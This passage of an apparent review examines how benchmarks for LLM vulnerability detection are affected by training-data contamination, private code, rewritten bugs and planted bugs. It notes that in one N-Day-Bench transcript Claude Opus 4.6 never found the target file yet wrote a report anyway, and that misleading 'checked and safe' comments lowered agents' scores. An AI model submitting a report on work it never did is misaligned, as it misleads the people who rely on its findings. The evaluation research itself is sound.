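The benefit was missing because two datasets can share a CVE number without sharing the vulnerable code, as each may contain a different function from the same fix commit. For all eight overlapping LineVul CVEs that Zibaeirad and Vieira checked by hand, the vulnerable function was only in the part of LineVul that they had not trained on. A contamination check that compares only CVE numbers will therefore count some items as leaked even though the model never saw the relevant code in that dataset.

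But their evidence does not support their estimate of how often this happens. They write that 84% of the 281 overlapping samples carried no usable signal, because 88 had the wrong type of weakness and 49 came from LineVul. Even if no sample is in both groups, they total only 137, or 49%. A wrong type also wouldn't stop a model from learning that the function is vulnerable, which is all that a yes-or-no question requires.

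### Familiar projects

A model can learn a lot about a project in training without encountering a particular bug in it. For example, it may learn where the project handles file uploads or what its helper functions do. Splitting bugs by date does not remove this knowledge, because most new bugs turn up in old projects.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CVE-Factory* that such familiarity explains why agents did worse on newer bugs. Their benchmark, LiveCVEBench, has 190 repair tasks from 153 projects, based on CVEs published between May and December 2025. An agent receives a complaint written as if by an ordinary user and has to find and repair the flaw. It passes if the attack no longer works and the software still functions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 42.3%.

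The researchers compared each model's results on CVEs from before and after its release date. Every model did worse on the later ones except Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one of the agent programs.

The agents also took longer to start editing on the later tasks. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit at step 10.3 on average, compared with step 6.4 on the earlier tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex began editing by step 6 on one earlier bug, but on a later one it explored for 34 steps and ran out of time while trying to set up its checking tools. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models may not have memorised the fixes, but knew the older code well enough to find the right place quickly.

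Using release dates makes memory of the fixes an even less likely cause, because training data usually ends months before a release. Szolnoki and Antal give March 2025 as the training cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, and every CVE in LiveCVEBench is from May 2025 or later. By that cutoff, all of the CVEs are new to the model, including those from before its release. The only obvious exception is fixes that came out well before their CVE records.

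But familiarity is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because a model that knows a project should know it equally well whether a bug was disclosed in August or December. Familiarity could produce a fall only if the later bugs came from less familiar projects or recently written code. This may have happened, since Luo and colleagues report that the kinds of vulnerable software were changing, with more flaws in AI tools. That change could also have made the later tasks harder regardless of what the models knew. A slow first edit is consistent with either explanation. The samples are also uneven, because few later bugs are available for testing a model released late in 2025.

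Szolnoki and Antal offer more direct evidence that other code from the same project can help, because they controlled what their models trained on. They fine-tuned small models on their Java methods, splitting the data in two ways. The random split could put methods from one project in both the training set and the test set, while the other split kept each project in only one set. UniXcoder's F1 score was 0.446 with the random split and 0.298 with separate projects, and GraphCodeBERT's fell from 0.343 to 0.256. Part of the difference may come from near-copies of the same method, which a random split can also put in both sets. These small models learned the task from a few thousand examples, so we can infer little about large models from the size of the effect.

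mufeedvh, in *N-Day-Bench*, describes a benchmark that deals with dates by replacing its bugs every month. An N-day is a vulnerability that has already been disclosed. The benchmark takes recent GitHub security advisories, restores each project to the last commit before the repair, and gives the model up to 24 commands with which to explore the code and write a report. A second model marks the report against an answer key.

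According to AI Beat, the benchmark uses only bugs disclosed after a model's cutoff. The April 2026 run scanned 1,000 advisories and kept 47. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100, GLM-5.1 80.1, Claude Opus 4.6 80.0, Kimi K2.5 77.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.5.

N-Day-Bench uses new bugs, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. But it accepts only projects with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub, which are the projects most likely to appear in models' training data. It also gives the model the rough location of the dangerous operation. A model that scores well could therefore do much worse on an obscure project or without that hint. The benchmark also cannot measure how much memorisation inflates scores, because it has no matching group of older bugs.

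The marking is also weak. At launch, the benchmark contained only vulnerable code, so it couldn't measure how often a model reports a flaw that isn't there. When a reader pointed this out, mufeedvh promised to add such a measure. Two other readers inspected the published transcripts and reported wrongly credited answers. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 never found the file in question, ran out of commands and wrote a report anyway, which the marking model graded "excellent". The reader who reported this case suspected that Claude had put the report together from similar bugs in its training data. If so, a model can earn points on a new bug by using general knowledge of past vulnerabilities.

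### Public and private Java code

With private code, it doesn't matter whether a bug is older than the model's training data, because the code, the fix and the explanation were never online. Dozono and colleagues built a private dataset because all ten datasets they list from comparable studies are based on open-source code.

The private set contains 35 bugs from Teamscale, a code-quality monitoring tool with more than 1.7 million lines of Java and TypeScript. CQSE, which sells Teamscale, employs two of the study's five authors. Security experts had confirmed every bug, and none has a CVE. The public set is the same 100 Java bugs as in the date split, each from a different project. In both sets the model had to name the methods that needed repair.

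| Model | Precision, public | Precision, private | Recall, public | Recall, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 22% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% | 26% | 74% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 45% | 76% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% | 43% | 42% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 62% | 36% | 68% | 46% |
| Average | 56% | 34% | 67% | 45% |

Every model did worse on the private code by every measure, and F1 fell by 15 to 29 points. Ten of the fifteen differences were statistically significant, though none of Gemini's were. This result is much clearer than the one from the date split. The models also reported more findings that matched no recorded bug. GPT-4o's precision and recall imply about 0.4 such findings per public item and 0.7 per private one.

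The public and private sets contain different mixes of bugs. Dozono and colleagues sorted the bugs into two broad groups because the private ones had no CWE numbers. The public set has 46 "access control" bugs and 54 "injection" bugs, in which outside input runs as a command or code. The private set has 25 access control bugs and 10 injection bugs.

The different proportions of bug types cannot explain the fall in recall. The private set has proportionally more access control bugs, and average recall on the public bugs was higher for access control (72%) than for injection (63%). With the private set's proportions, public recall would have been about 70% instead of 67%.

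The kinds of bugs in each group matter more. All 46 public access control bugs are path traversals like Zip Slip, because CWE-22 is the only type in the public set that Dozono and colleagues counted as access control. The private group could include quite different flaws, such as a missing check on whether a user may see a certain report. To find a bug like that, a reader has to know who should be allowed to do what, and the files may not show this. Scores also fell most for access control, where average F1 dropped by 27 points, compared with 16 for injection. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.45 for access control but rose slightly for injection, from 0.63 to 0.67. That rise is weak evidence because there were only ten private injection bugs. Still, if remembering public bugs were the main cause of the drops, one would expect GPT-4o to score lower on the private injection bugs too.

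The difference could have other causes. All 35 private bugs come from one product, whose code may be unusually hard to follow or whose files may be unusually long. Naming any method changed by the fix also counted as a success, so a bug whose fix changed ten methods was easier to get right than one whose fix changed a single method. The statistical tests show that these models perform differently on these two sets, but they cannot show that private code is harder in general, as Dozono and colleagues acknowledge. They cite an earlier comparison of code completion and summarisation, in which performance fell significantly on private C++ code but not on private C#.

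Dozono and colleagues nevertheless call their results strong evidence that contamination inflates scores. The results better support the narrower claim that scores on public Java bugs were a poor guide to how these models would do on Teamscale, whatever the cause. A company deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know that, but not how much of the gap in scores came from memorization. Judging whether models understand code does require knowing the cause, which this comparison doesn't establish.

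### A company's own bugs

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), two Airbnb employees, tested newer models on the company's own code in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*. They collected confirmed bugs from Airbnb staff, hired testers and outside researchers' reports, and kept those with a known fix. In the first of two tasks, an agent reviewed the pull request that had introduced a bug, which they could identify with confidence in 40 cases. In the second, the agent searched the code as it stood just before the fix, in 49 cases.

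The agents did not know what they were looking for, or whether there was anything to find. A separate model, GPT-5.5, compared their reports with the original ticket and decided whether acting on them would have largely removed the problem. The table shows the share of bugs found, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Reviewing the pull request (40 bugs) | Searching the code (49 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
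| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5–67.1) | 61.2% (47.2–73.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1–48.0) | 71.4% (57.6–82.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7–32.0) | 36.7% (24.7–50.7) |

Each figure comes from a single run, and most intervals are 25 to 30 points wide. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found only one reliable difference between models, which was that GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.7 at reviewing pull requests. They also had a model revise the instructions once, which changed the scores by no more than about eight points, well within the noise.

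These results cannot show how much contamination inflates public scores, because there is no comparable public set. Comparing them with an existing public benchmark would not help, because scores depend so heavily on the task. For example, Sonnet 4.6 found 33% of the bugs in one task and 71% in the other, on code from the same company. Opus 4.7 opened no files in 12 of its 40 pull request reviews.

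They do show that recent models can find a good share of real bugs in code that was never public. The second task was easier than it sounds, though, because the agent started from a list of files to audit and its instructions included worked examples of flaws common at Airbnb. A language model had also screened the 49 bugs and kept only those it could recognise in the code before the fix but not after it, which probably removed some of the subtler ones.

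Private code can contain mistakes that are publicly documented. In three cases the flaw was an unsafe way of calling SnakeYAML, a public library for reading configuration files, and a 2022 CVE covers the danger of that call. Sonnet 4.6 searched for the pattern and reported it, while GPT-5.5 read the same files and reported nothing. No model could have memorised Airbnb's code, but a model could have learned from public sources that this call is dangerous. This is ordinary expertise, which human reviewers also depend on. A good score on private bugs therefore can't come from memorised answers, but it may still come from recognising familiar patterns.

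### What outsiders cannot check

Private bugs are useful only until they become public. Dozono and colleagues decided not to publish theirs, partly to protect CQSE's intellectual property and partly because publication would let the bugs into training data. They offer the set to individual research groups on request. A public date split stops being useful much sooner, because each new model has a later training cutoff. The 2025 bugs in CWE-Trace already predate the cutoffs of many current models.

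With private code, however, readers have to take a great deal on trust. The audits of Big-Vul and Devign found that most of the "vulnerable" labels were wrong, and they were possible only because anyone could download the data and read the functions. Nobody outside CQSE or Airbnb can audit these bugs without the company's cooperation, so outsiders can't check whether the private access control bugs are harder than path traversal, whether an unmatched report was a false alarm, or whether a fix changed the right methods.

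Airbnb's scores also depend on how GPT-5.5, one of the three models tested, marked the reports. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri say that it may have favoured its own reports and that they have not measured this. Because the data is private, only Airbnb can mark the reports again. It says it plans repeated runs on a larger collection.

Testing also requires sending the private code to the companies that make the models. Dozono and colleagues used only providers under contract with CQSE. If a provider still kept the code and trained on it, the next test would be contaminated. Outsiders would be even less likely to notice this than with public bugs, because they could not search for the code themselves.

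## Rewritten versions of known bugs

Private bugs are scarce, and outsiders cannot check them. Researchers can instead rewrite the code containing a public bug without changing what the program does. A model that works out its answer from the code should give the same answer for both versions, while one that has memorised the original text may no longer recognise the bug.

The original and rewritten code contain the same bugs, so a lower score on the rewritten code can't mean that its bugs are subtler or come from a more obscure project. This avoids the main weakness of comparing old bugs with new ones. The rewriting may still lower the score by making the code strange and hard to follow. A model may also score well on the rewritten code because it remembers the bug, even though the code looks different.

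A simplified loop with the Zip Slip flaw shows how memory could survive:

```
original                            rewritten
for each entry in the archive:      while the archive has another entry:
    write the entry to its file         item = the next entry

write item to its file
```

Both loops write the same files, and neither checks where a file will end up. The published advisory describes both loops equally well, so a model that recognises the library from the rest of the code can still answer from memory.

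### Editing code without changing its behaviour

Most published edits are simple. Researchers rename variables and functions, reformat the code, add or delete comments, swap one kind of loop for another, reorder items whose order doesn't matter, or insert code that never runs. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) used eleven such edits and checked that the results still looked like code that people write. It measured this with cross-entropy, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better, and the edits did not increase it.

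Researchers also have to check that an edit doesn't change the program's behaviour. *RUSTMIZAN* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in programs written in Rust, includes a tool that automates much of this check. The tool uses standard Rust software, so renaming a function also updates every call to it, and it rejects any edited program that no longer compiles. *RUSTMIZAN* tested 17 edits on each of four public packages. In 61 of the 68 combinations, the edited package compiled and passed all of its regression tests, which developers keep to catch accidental changes in behaviour. The other seven failed to compile, so the tool would have rejected them.

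Regression tests mostly check ordinary behaviour, so an edit that accidentally fixed the vulnerability could still pass them all. To guard against this, the bugs in VJBench-trans, a 2023 collection of rewritten Java vulnerabilities, were reproduced again after the code was restructured.

The answer key has to change along with the code. If an edit adds three lines at the top of a file, a flaw on line 40 moves to line 43. The *RUSTMIZAN* tool keeps track of vulnerable lines in three ways, depending on the edit:

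- For reformatting and inserted text, it puts a uniquely numbered comment above each vulnerable line. The comment moves with the line, and the tool reads its new position and then deletes it.
- Some edits discard all comments, so the tool searches for the exact text of the vulnerable line instead.
- For renaming, it keeps a list of old and new names and checks that the line is still where it should be.

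The tool can't identify the vulnerable line by searching for its text if the same line appears twice in a file. In that case, it leaves the file unchanged and edits only the rest of the package. This happened in 29 of the benchmark's 173 test items. Their labels stay correct, but a model that has memorized the vulnerable file can still rely on that memory.

### What earlier studies found

VJBench-trans contains 150 rewritten bugs, made from 50 originals by renaming, restructuring, or both. It was used to test whether models could repair vulnerabilities, not find them. *RUSTMIZAN* cites it as one of several studies in which performance dropped by 24–49% after edits. Researchers have taken these drops as evidence of memorisation.

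Those percentages are hard to compare, and they are weak evidence of how well models find vulnerabilities. The lower end comes from CodeMorph, where code completion accuracy fell by about a quarter on average. The upper end is the largest reduction in the number of correct repairs in DEFECTS4J-TRANS. Both tasks require the model to write code that fits the unfamiliar names and structure around it, so some of these drops may occur because the code is harder to write, not because the model can no longer rely on code it memorized.

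The drops were much smaller when Risse and Böhme tested detection directly. They trained six small code models, five of them from a public leaderboard for vulnerability detection, on labelled functions. Editing the test functions lowered accuracy by an average of 0.025 on Devign's data, and F1 by 0.043 on a second dataset, VulDeePecker (both on a scale from 0 to 1).

They then asked whether training on edited code would make the models ignore such edits. Let $s(A,B)$ be the score of a model trained on data $A$ and tested on data $B$. The original training and test sets are $T$ and $E$, and a subscript shows which edit was applied to a set. For every pair of different edits $j$ and $k$, Risse and Böhme calculated

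$$s(T,E_k)-s(T,E),\qquad s(T_k,E_k)-s(T,E),\qquad s(T_k,E_j)-s(T,E).$$

Editing only the test code lowered the models' accuracy on Devign and their F1 on VulDeePecker. Making the same edit to the training code recovered 69% of the lost accuracy and 66% of the lost F1. Making a different edit to the training code increased the average losses by 30% and 78%, respectively. The models had adapted to one particular edit without learning that such changes are irrelevant in general. A high score on rewritten code may therefore mean only that the developer trained the model on similar rewrites.

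A small drop in accuracy on rewritten code proves little, as results from the same six models show. Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs, a collection of 13,100 "vulnerable" functions from Devign and their repaired versions. The models trained on Devign's ordinary data had an average accuracy on these pairs that was worse than guessing. Their answers had hardly changed when the text of the code changed, but they also did not change when the flaw was fixed.

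Wrong labels may account for part of that failure. Risse and Böhme inspected 100 functions that Devign labels vulnerable and judged 68 to be vulnerable and 23 not, with 9 undecided. Ding and colleagues had found only 24% of the labels in the same dataset to be correct. The two teams presumably applied different standards, and the gap between their results shows how much such audits depend on who does them.

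In their 2025 re-test of pretrained models on PrimeVul, Li and colleagues found larger effects from some edits. They rewrote conditions and loops in four ways, turning 23,144 test functions into 48,182 equivalent ones. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on vulnerable and on safe functions, fell by an average of 1.3% to 15.8%, depending on the edit. Splitting a compound condition into separate steps reduced it least, and edits that moved whole blocks of code reduced it most. UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average, which Li and colleagues suggest is because it was originally trained, in part, to treat different versions of the same code alike.

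Memorization probably doesn't explain the larger falls in score. Li and colleagues point out that moving blocks of code apart makes it harder to follow a value from where the program sets it to where the program uses it. The two test sets also differ in their mix of functions. The team made a separate copy for every place where an edit was possible, so a function with ten loops appears far more often in the rewritten set than a function with one. If long functions are harder, the score would fall even for a model that gave every rewritten function the same answer as the original.

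Two further experiments by Li and colleagues show that a model's score can drop for unexpected reasons. In one, they replaced all names and text strings with neutral labels such as `VAR0`. This should have lowered accuracy sharply if the models relied heavily on remembered names, but average balanced accuracy fell by only 1%. The models raised fewer false alarms and missed more bugs, mainly because they answered "safe" more often. In the other experiment, the team removed the line breaks from the test code given to PDBERT, a small model trained on code that had them. Its performance fell by about 6.9%. Removing line breaks doesn't affect whether C code is vulnerable or whether a bug is already known. Performance fell because the model hadn't trained on code in that format.

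### Edits that do change the behaviour

To catch a model that answers "vulnerable" to everything, researchers can also include edits that change the right answer by adding or removing the flaw. *SV-TrustEval-C* (Li, Branco and colleagues, 2025) did this with 377 files from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of artificial C programs, each of which contains a safe and an unsafe version of the same function. The files cover 82 types of weakness. Combining the two versions under different conditions produced 1,286 safe and 1,297 unsafe programs that compile.

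In outline, one of these programs looks like this:

```
if (condition):
    copy the data without checking its length
else:
    check the length, then copy the data
```

The program is unsafe if the condition is true and safe if it is false, and the rest of the code is the same. In a third kind of variant, called "impaired", the program runs neither the unsafe nor the safe code and just prints a message. It has no vulnerability, but only because it no longer performs its original function. To answer correctly, a model has to work out which branch will run.

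The benchmark has 9,401 multiple-choice questions about such programs. Some ask whether one part of the code affects another, and Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the eleven models, got about 69% of these right. The models were worse at predicting how a changed program would behave. Llama 3.1 405B got 45% right without worked examples and 63% with them, while GPT-4-turbo got 42% and 52%. Most of the smaller models scored close to a third, as they would by guessing among the three behaviours. According to Li, Branco and colleagues, many models tended to answer "unsafe" even when the dangerous code was on a path that never runs. This is better evidence of pattern matching than a drop in accuracy after renaming, because the code contains the dangerous pattern without being vulnerable.

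The team also calculated "consistency", the share of cases in which a model got both the original program and a question about its variant right. This averaged below 50% on the questions about changed behaviour. The figure can mislead because it can never be higher than the model's accuracy on the original programs. Gemma-7B chose the right repair in 42% of cases when it had worked examples, the best result of any model, yet its consistency on that task was zero. It had labelled more than 99% of the safe original programs unsafe, so its consistency had almost no chance of being higher. Those false alarms are already a reason not to put much trust in the 42%, and the zero adds no further evidence.

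These results come from older models tested under harsh conditions. Li, Branco and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens, so the models could not write out their reasoning. They also left out OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, because of cost. Juliet's programs are much simpler than real software, and any developer could have trained a model on them. The team removed the most obvious clues, for example by replacing names containing "good" or "bad" with words such as "cat" and "apple".

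SecLLMHolmes, a 2024 benchmark, had tested misleading clues on a smaller scale, using 228 code samples, 48 of them handwritten, that covered eight types of weakness. Adding reassuring names, for example, reduced the models' accuracy. Being misled is a separate problem from memorisation, since it can happen with code a model has never seen. A test therefore needs to keep neutral and misleading edits apart.

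### Current agents on rewritten Rust code

*RUSTMIZAN* makes that separation and tests newer models. It starts from 42 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 25 Rust packages, dating from 2018 to 2025. Rust prevents most memory errors, but programmers can switch off some of its protections, and it doesn't prevent some other mistakes. For each bug, the team produced up to three versions that compile: the whole package, the affected file, and the affected function, the last two with the code they need to compile. They did the same for the repaired code where a fix existed, which gave 173 test items, 95 vulnerable and 78 repaired. Two reviewers independently identified the vulnerable lines.

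Four models worked as agents that could read files, run commands and compile the code. They had to say whether the code was vulnerable, name the type of weakness, and list the vulnerable functions and lines. The table gives their accuracy on the yes-or-no question for the original code, and their F1 for vulnerable lines on all four versions:

| Model | Detection accuracy | Line F1, original | Line F1, neutral edits | Line F1, Rust-specific edits | Line F1, misleading cues |
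|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7% | 23.2% | 19.7% | 24.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT 5.4 | 64.2% | 17.5% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2% | 23.1% | 20.7% | 22.2% | 19.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.1% | 20.2% | 25.2% | 19.6% | 14.7% |
| Average change from original | | | −0.5 points | −0.7 points | −5.6 points |

The scoring counts runs without a readable answer file as wrong, which lowers Gemini's and Qwen's detection accuracy to hardly better than the 54.9% that always answering "vulnerable" would give. Gemini wrote its answer in the wrong place in 20 of 173 runs, and Qwen produced no usable answer in 17, nearly always because it reached the message limit. Without those runs, Gemini would be at 65% and Qwen at 62%, close to the other two models. These failures are a weakness in an agent, but they don't show whether the model understands the code.

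The line scores are low partly because the marking is strict. An agent gets no credit for naming the line next to the vulnerable one, and every extra line it names lowers its score. The agents named at least one correct line in 37% to 47% of the vulnerable items. They did much better when they had less code to search. Claude's line F1 was 17.9% on whole packages and 39.4% on single functions, although the two groups don't contain exactly the same bugs.

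The neutral edits include new names, new formatting, equivalent loops and harmless comments. They hardly changed the average score, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.3. The Rust-specific edits had a similarly small effect. The team concludes that these scores show no clear sign of contamination.

However, the average combines changes in both directions. Three models lost between 1.1 and 3.5 points after the neutral edits, and Qwen gained 5.0. Memory is unlikely to explain Qwen's gain, since new names can't help a model remember old code. The gain could be chance, because each item was run only once, or Qwen may have finished more of its runs on the edited code.

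The edits may also have revealed where the vulnerable lines are. The tool puts neutral comments around those lines and renames things within ten lines of them. A model could use the odd names and new comments to find the bug, which would raise its score without any better understanding of the code and might cancel out a drop from disrupted memory. *RUSTMIZAN* doesn't report testing this.

The misleading cues are comments that falsely describe the code as checked and safe, names that imply the same, and inserted code that never becomes part of the program. They lowered average line F1 by 5.6 points, or 27% of the original score, with an interval from 2.3 to 9.9 points. Claude's score fell the most, by 10.3 points. GPT's and Gemini's scores each fell by about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

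The neutral version is a better baseline for the misleading cues than the original code, because the tool deletes all existing comments before creating either the neutral or the misleading version. Some of those comments name the CVE that the code fixes. Compared with the neutral version, the average fall is 5.1 points, so most of the fall from the original code comes from the misleading material. Believing a comment is often reasonable, since programmers write comments to explain their code. But it is a serious weakness in a security review, because the person who wrote the flaw usually thought the code was safe, and an attacker could write a false comment on purpose.

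The team later ran a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, on the 95 vulnerable items. Its line F1 was about 40%, compared with 24% to 30% for the other four models on the same items, and it named at least one correct line in about three quarters of the items. More reasoning effort made no measurable difference. But the Opus 5 runs used only the original code, so they don't show whether it would still do better on the edited versions.

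### A model that had memorised the answers

A flat score after neutral edits is meaningful only if the edits would have lowered the score of a model that relied on memory. *RUSTMIZAN* tested this by deliberately contaminating three small open models, training each one ten times over on the benchmark's original items and their answers. Line F1 on those items rose by 47 to 72 points. The neutral and misleading edits then lowered it by 44 to 77 points, removing most or all of the gain.

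So the edits do work against one kind of memory. They worked much less well against others, as the results for two of the contaminated models show:

| Contaminated model | What it had to find | Original | Neutral edits | Misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | vulnerable lines (F1) | 69.1% | 17.7% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | vulnerable functions (F1) | 71.6% | 67.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | vulnerable lines (F1) | 78.7% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
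| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | vulnerable functions (F1) | 82.1% | 61.4% | 50.0% |

Before the extra training, neither model scored above 12% at finding vulnerable functions or lines in the original code. After it, both found most of the vulnerable functions in the neutrally edited code, even though the tool had renamed many of them. The misleading edits did not lower the trained models' accuracy on the yes-or-no question. Qwen3-4B was 94.7% accurate on the original code and 95.9% on the misleading version, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was 100% accurate on both. Without the extra training, the two models scored 45% and 47% on the misleading version.

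The two models had been given the answers, but a researcher who saw only those detection scores would conclude that they were excellent at finding vulnerabilities and immune to misleading comments. The third model, Llama 3.1 8B, dropped from 81% to 66% detection accuracy with the misleading cues. A steady yes-or-no score is therefore very weak evidence against memorisation. Yes-or-no questions are the most common kind in this field, so this applies to many published results.

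The models probably recognised each item from the parts that the edits left unchanged. Renaming near the flaw leaves almost all of a package of several thousand lines intact. Line scores fell further, partly because lines move and memorised line numbers are then wrong. That can't be the whole reason, because the Rust-specific edits also move lines, and the two Qwen models still had a line F1 of about 60% after them.

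The control also differs from real training, because ten passes over the exact test items produce a much more literal memory than a developer's training run that includes a fix commit and a few articles. A model is more likely to retain an idea from an article, for example that a certain function in a certain library frees the same memory twice, and that idea still applies when a variable is renamed. The line scores of the four larger models stayed flat, which makes it unlikely that they were reciting the benchmark's text, but they could still have known some of the bugs.

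One transcript suggests that the models did have some prior knowledge. An automatic search of a small part of the agents' logs found a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, while examining the widely used Rust library smallvec, named CVE-2018-20991 unprompted, along with the advisory number, the affected version and the lines it suspected. *RUSTMIZAN* presents this as a case of recall, and it clearly is. However, that CVE is not among the benchmark's 42 bugs, so Gemini seems to have recalled a different flaw in the same library.

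Mild edits leave too much of this knowledge usable, and stronger ones might disturb more of it. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) found that combining more varied edits caused far more errors in programs that recognise equivalent code. But heavier rewriting also makes the code less like anything a programmer would write and may make the task harder for everyone, so a drop in a model's performance becomes harder to interpret. Testing human reviewers on the same code would help to identify the cause, because a drop that people share probably comes from the code and not from a model's memory. None of these studies reports how people did on the rewritten versions.

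### Bugs planted in real software

Test builders can avoid part of this problem by planting a new bug in existing software instead of disguising a known one. No advisory or fix for the new bug exists yet, so no model can have memorised one.

The best-known example is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held from 2023 to 2025. The organisers planted artificial vulnerabilities in widely used open-source C and Java programs, and teams built systems that had to find and repair them without human help. The programs in the 2024 semifinal included the Linux kernel, the web server nginx and SQLite. In August 2025, DARPA reported that the seven finalists' systems had together found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and repaired 43. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities, 6 in C programs and 12 in Java.

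This is strong evidence that automated systems can find new flaws in large programs. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the teams combined them with older methods such as fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. Fuzzing can trigger a planted bug without any understanding of the code. The totals don't show which finds depended on a model reading the code correctly.

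The bugs were planted in real programs, so a system had to search code with all its history and complexity. The bugs themselves were probably less realistic. The organisers had to score finds automatically, so a system generally proved a find by supplying an input that triggered an error detector while the program ran. That favours memory errors over flaws such as a missing access check, which don't cause a crash. An expert who plants a bug also knows that it has to be findable, whereas a real bug may survive for years because it depends on an unlikely combination of conditions.

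The 18 unplanned finds show that the systems were not limited to the organisers' idea of a bug. But recall can be calculated only for the planted bugs, because nobody knows how many other real vulnerabilities those programs contained.

A model that knows the fix for an old public bug already has the answer, and planting a new bug doesn't rule out help from memory either. The original programs are public, so a model that knows SQLite's source code well might notice a planted change only because the text differs from what it remembers. It could then flag the right line without working out why the new version is dangerous.

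Builders can also add a flaw to a bug that is already public, which puts an agent that relies on memory at a disadvantage. Collinear AI did this in the CWE-bench task described earlier, and three of four agents missed the added code path. An agent that traced the data through the program would have had no reason to stop at the paths described in public write-ups. However, this is a single task, and the agents may have missed the path for another reason, such as running out of time.

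## Searching whole projects, and the cost of false alarms

In practice, people usually give a model a whole project with thousands of functions instead of asking it to judge one suspicious function. The model returns a list of reports, each describing a flaw and where it is.

Searching a whole project changes the scoring, because someone has to decide whether any of the reports describes the known bug and how to score the others. A report that matches no known bug may be a mistake, or it may describe a real flaw that nobody has recorded. Finding out takes time from someone who knows the code, and this lost time is the main harm of a false alarm.

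### Matching a report to a known bug

Suppose a tool searches the old version of zt-zip and returns three invented reports:

1. `process` joins a name from the archive to the output folder without checking where the result lies, so an archive can overwrite files elsewhere.
2. `ZipUtil` handles untrusted archives and may be open to path traversal.
3. `process` sets no limit on the size of the unpacked files, so a small archive could fill the disk.

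Report 1 describes the Zip Slip bug. Report 2 identifies the right file and type of weakness but not the fault, and a model could have written it after seeing only the class name. Report 3 describes a different issue, which might be real. If the scorer accepts any mention of path traversal in the right file, report 2 counts as a success.

These reports are numerous and written in prose, so researchers usually have a language model act as judge and match them to known vulnerabilities. A lenient judge raises recall by crediting vague reports. If the judge is too strict, it rejects correct reports, which lowers recall and makes the tool look noisier because those reports are counted as unmatched. N-Day-Bench's judge was too lenient when it gave top marks to a report about a file the model had never found.

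### HoF-Bench

AISLE, a company that sells AI-based vulnerability detection, publishes a "Hall of Fame" of the CVEs its systems have found. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva et al., 2026) turns 95 of these CVEs into a benchmark that tests whether other models can find the same bugs. The bugs come from eight projects, four written in C (OpenSSL, GnuTLS, the Apache web server and curl) and four in PHP or JavaScript (pearweb, FOGProject, OpenEMR and WeKan).

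The benchmark fixes each project at one commit that still contains the bugs. For each bug, it also supplies a list of one to seven files to analyse. The list comes from the answer key and always includes the main vulnerable file, so the model doesn't have to work out where in the project to look. The listed files contain a median of 911 lines. A run then goes as follows:

1. In half of the runs, the model first writes a short briefing on what the component does and where outside input enters it. It can request up to three text searches of the whole project.
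2. The model reads the listed files and reports up to five possible flaws.
3. Three reviews, one after another, challenge each report, and an arbiter decides whether to keep it.
4. A separate model, GPT-5.6 terra, compares the remaining reports with the answer key.

The judge gives credit only if a report matches the CVE's code path, root cause, attack condition and impact. Verdicts of "partial", "no match" and "insufficient evidence" earn no credit. The judge isn't told which model wrote the report.

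Simecek and colleagues tested ten small or inexpensive models and no frontier models. Each model made four passes over all 95 bugs with the briefing and four without. The best, GPT-5.6 luna, rediscovered 65 of the 95 (68%) in four passes, with or without the briefing. DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62, GPT-5.4 mini found 58, and the weakest model, Mistral Small 4, found 38.

Repeating the search helped a lot, since a single pass found on average only 68% of the bugs that the same model found in four. Using different models helped a little more. One pass by each of the four best models would find 68 bugs on average, and all forty runs with the briefing found 84 in total.

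The briefing did much less. Across 950 pairings of a model with a bug, the models succeeded in 514 with the briefing and 493 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the number of distinct findings rose from 1,664 to 2,088, so a reviewer would have had 4.1 findings to read for each rediscovered CVE instead of 3.4. If the gain was real, each additional rediscovery came with about 20 additional findings.

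Filtering the reports more heavily did not clearly improve the results either. Simecek and colleagues looked at 645 findings that one or two rounds of review would have kept but the full procedure rejected. The judge found that 70 of them correctly described the CVE.

The results varied more with the programming language than with the type of weakness. The table shows recall after four passes with the briefing:

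| Language | Bugs | Median model | Best model | Missed by all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

The same order appears within a single type of flaw. Among the 37 bugs in login and permission checks, an average of 8.1 of the ten models found each JavaScript bug, 5.8 each PHP bug and 3.0 each C bug. Simecek and colleagues suspect that the evidence in the C programs is spread over many function calls, often outside the listed files. OpenSSL and curl have also had years of expert review and automated testing, so the bugs left in them may be unusually subtle. The gap between languages may therefore have as much to do with these four projects as with C.

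### What the 65 rediscoveries measure

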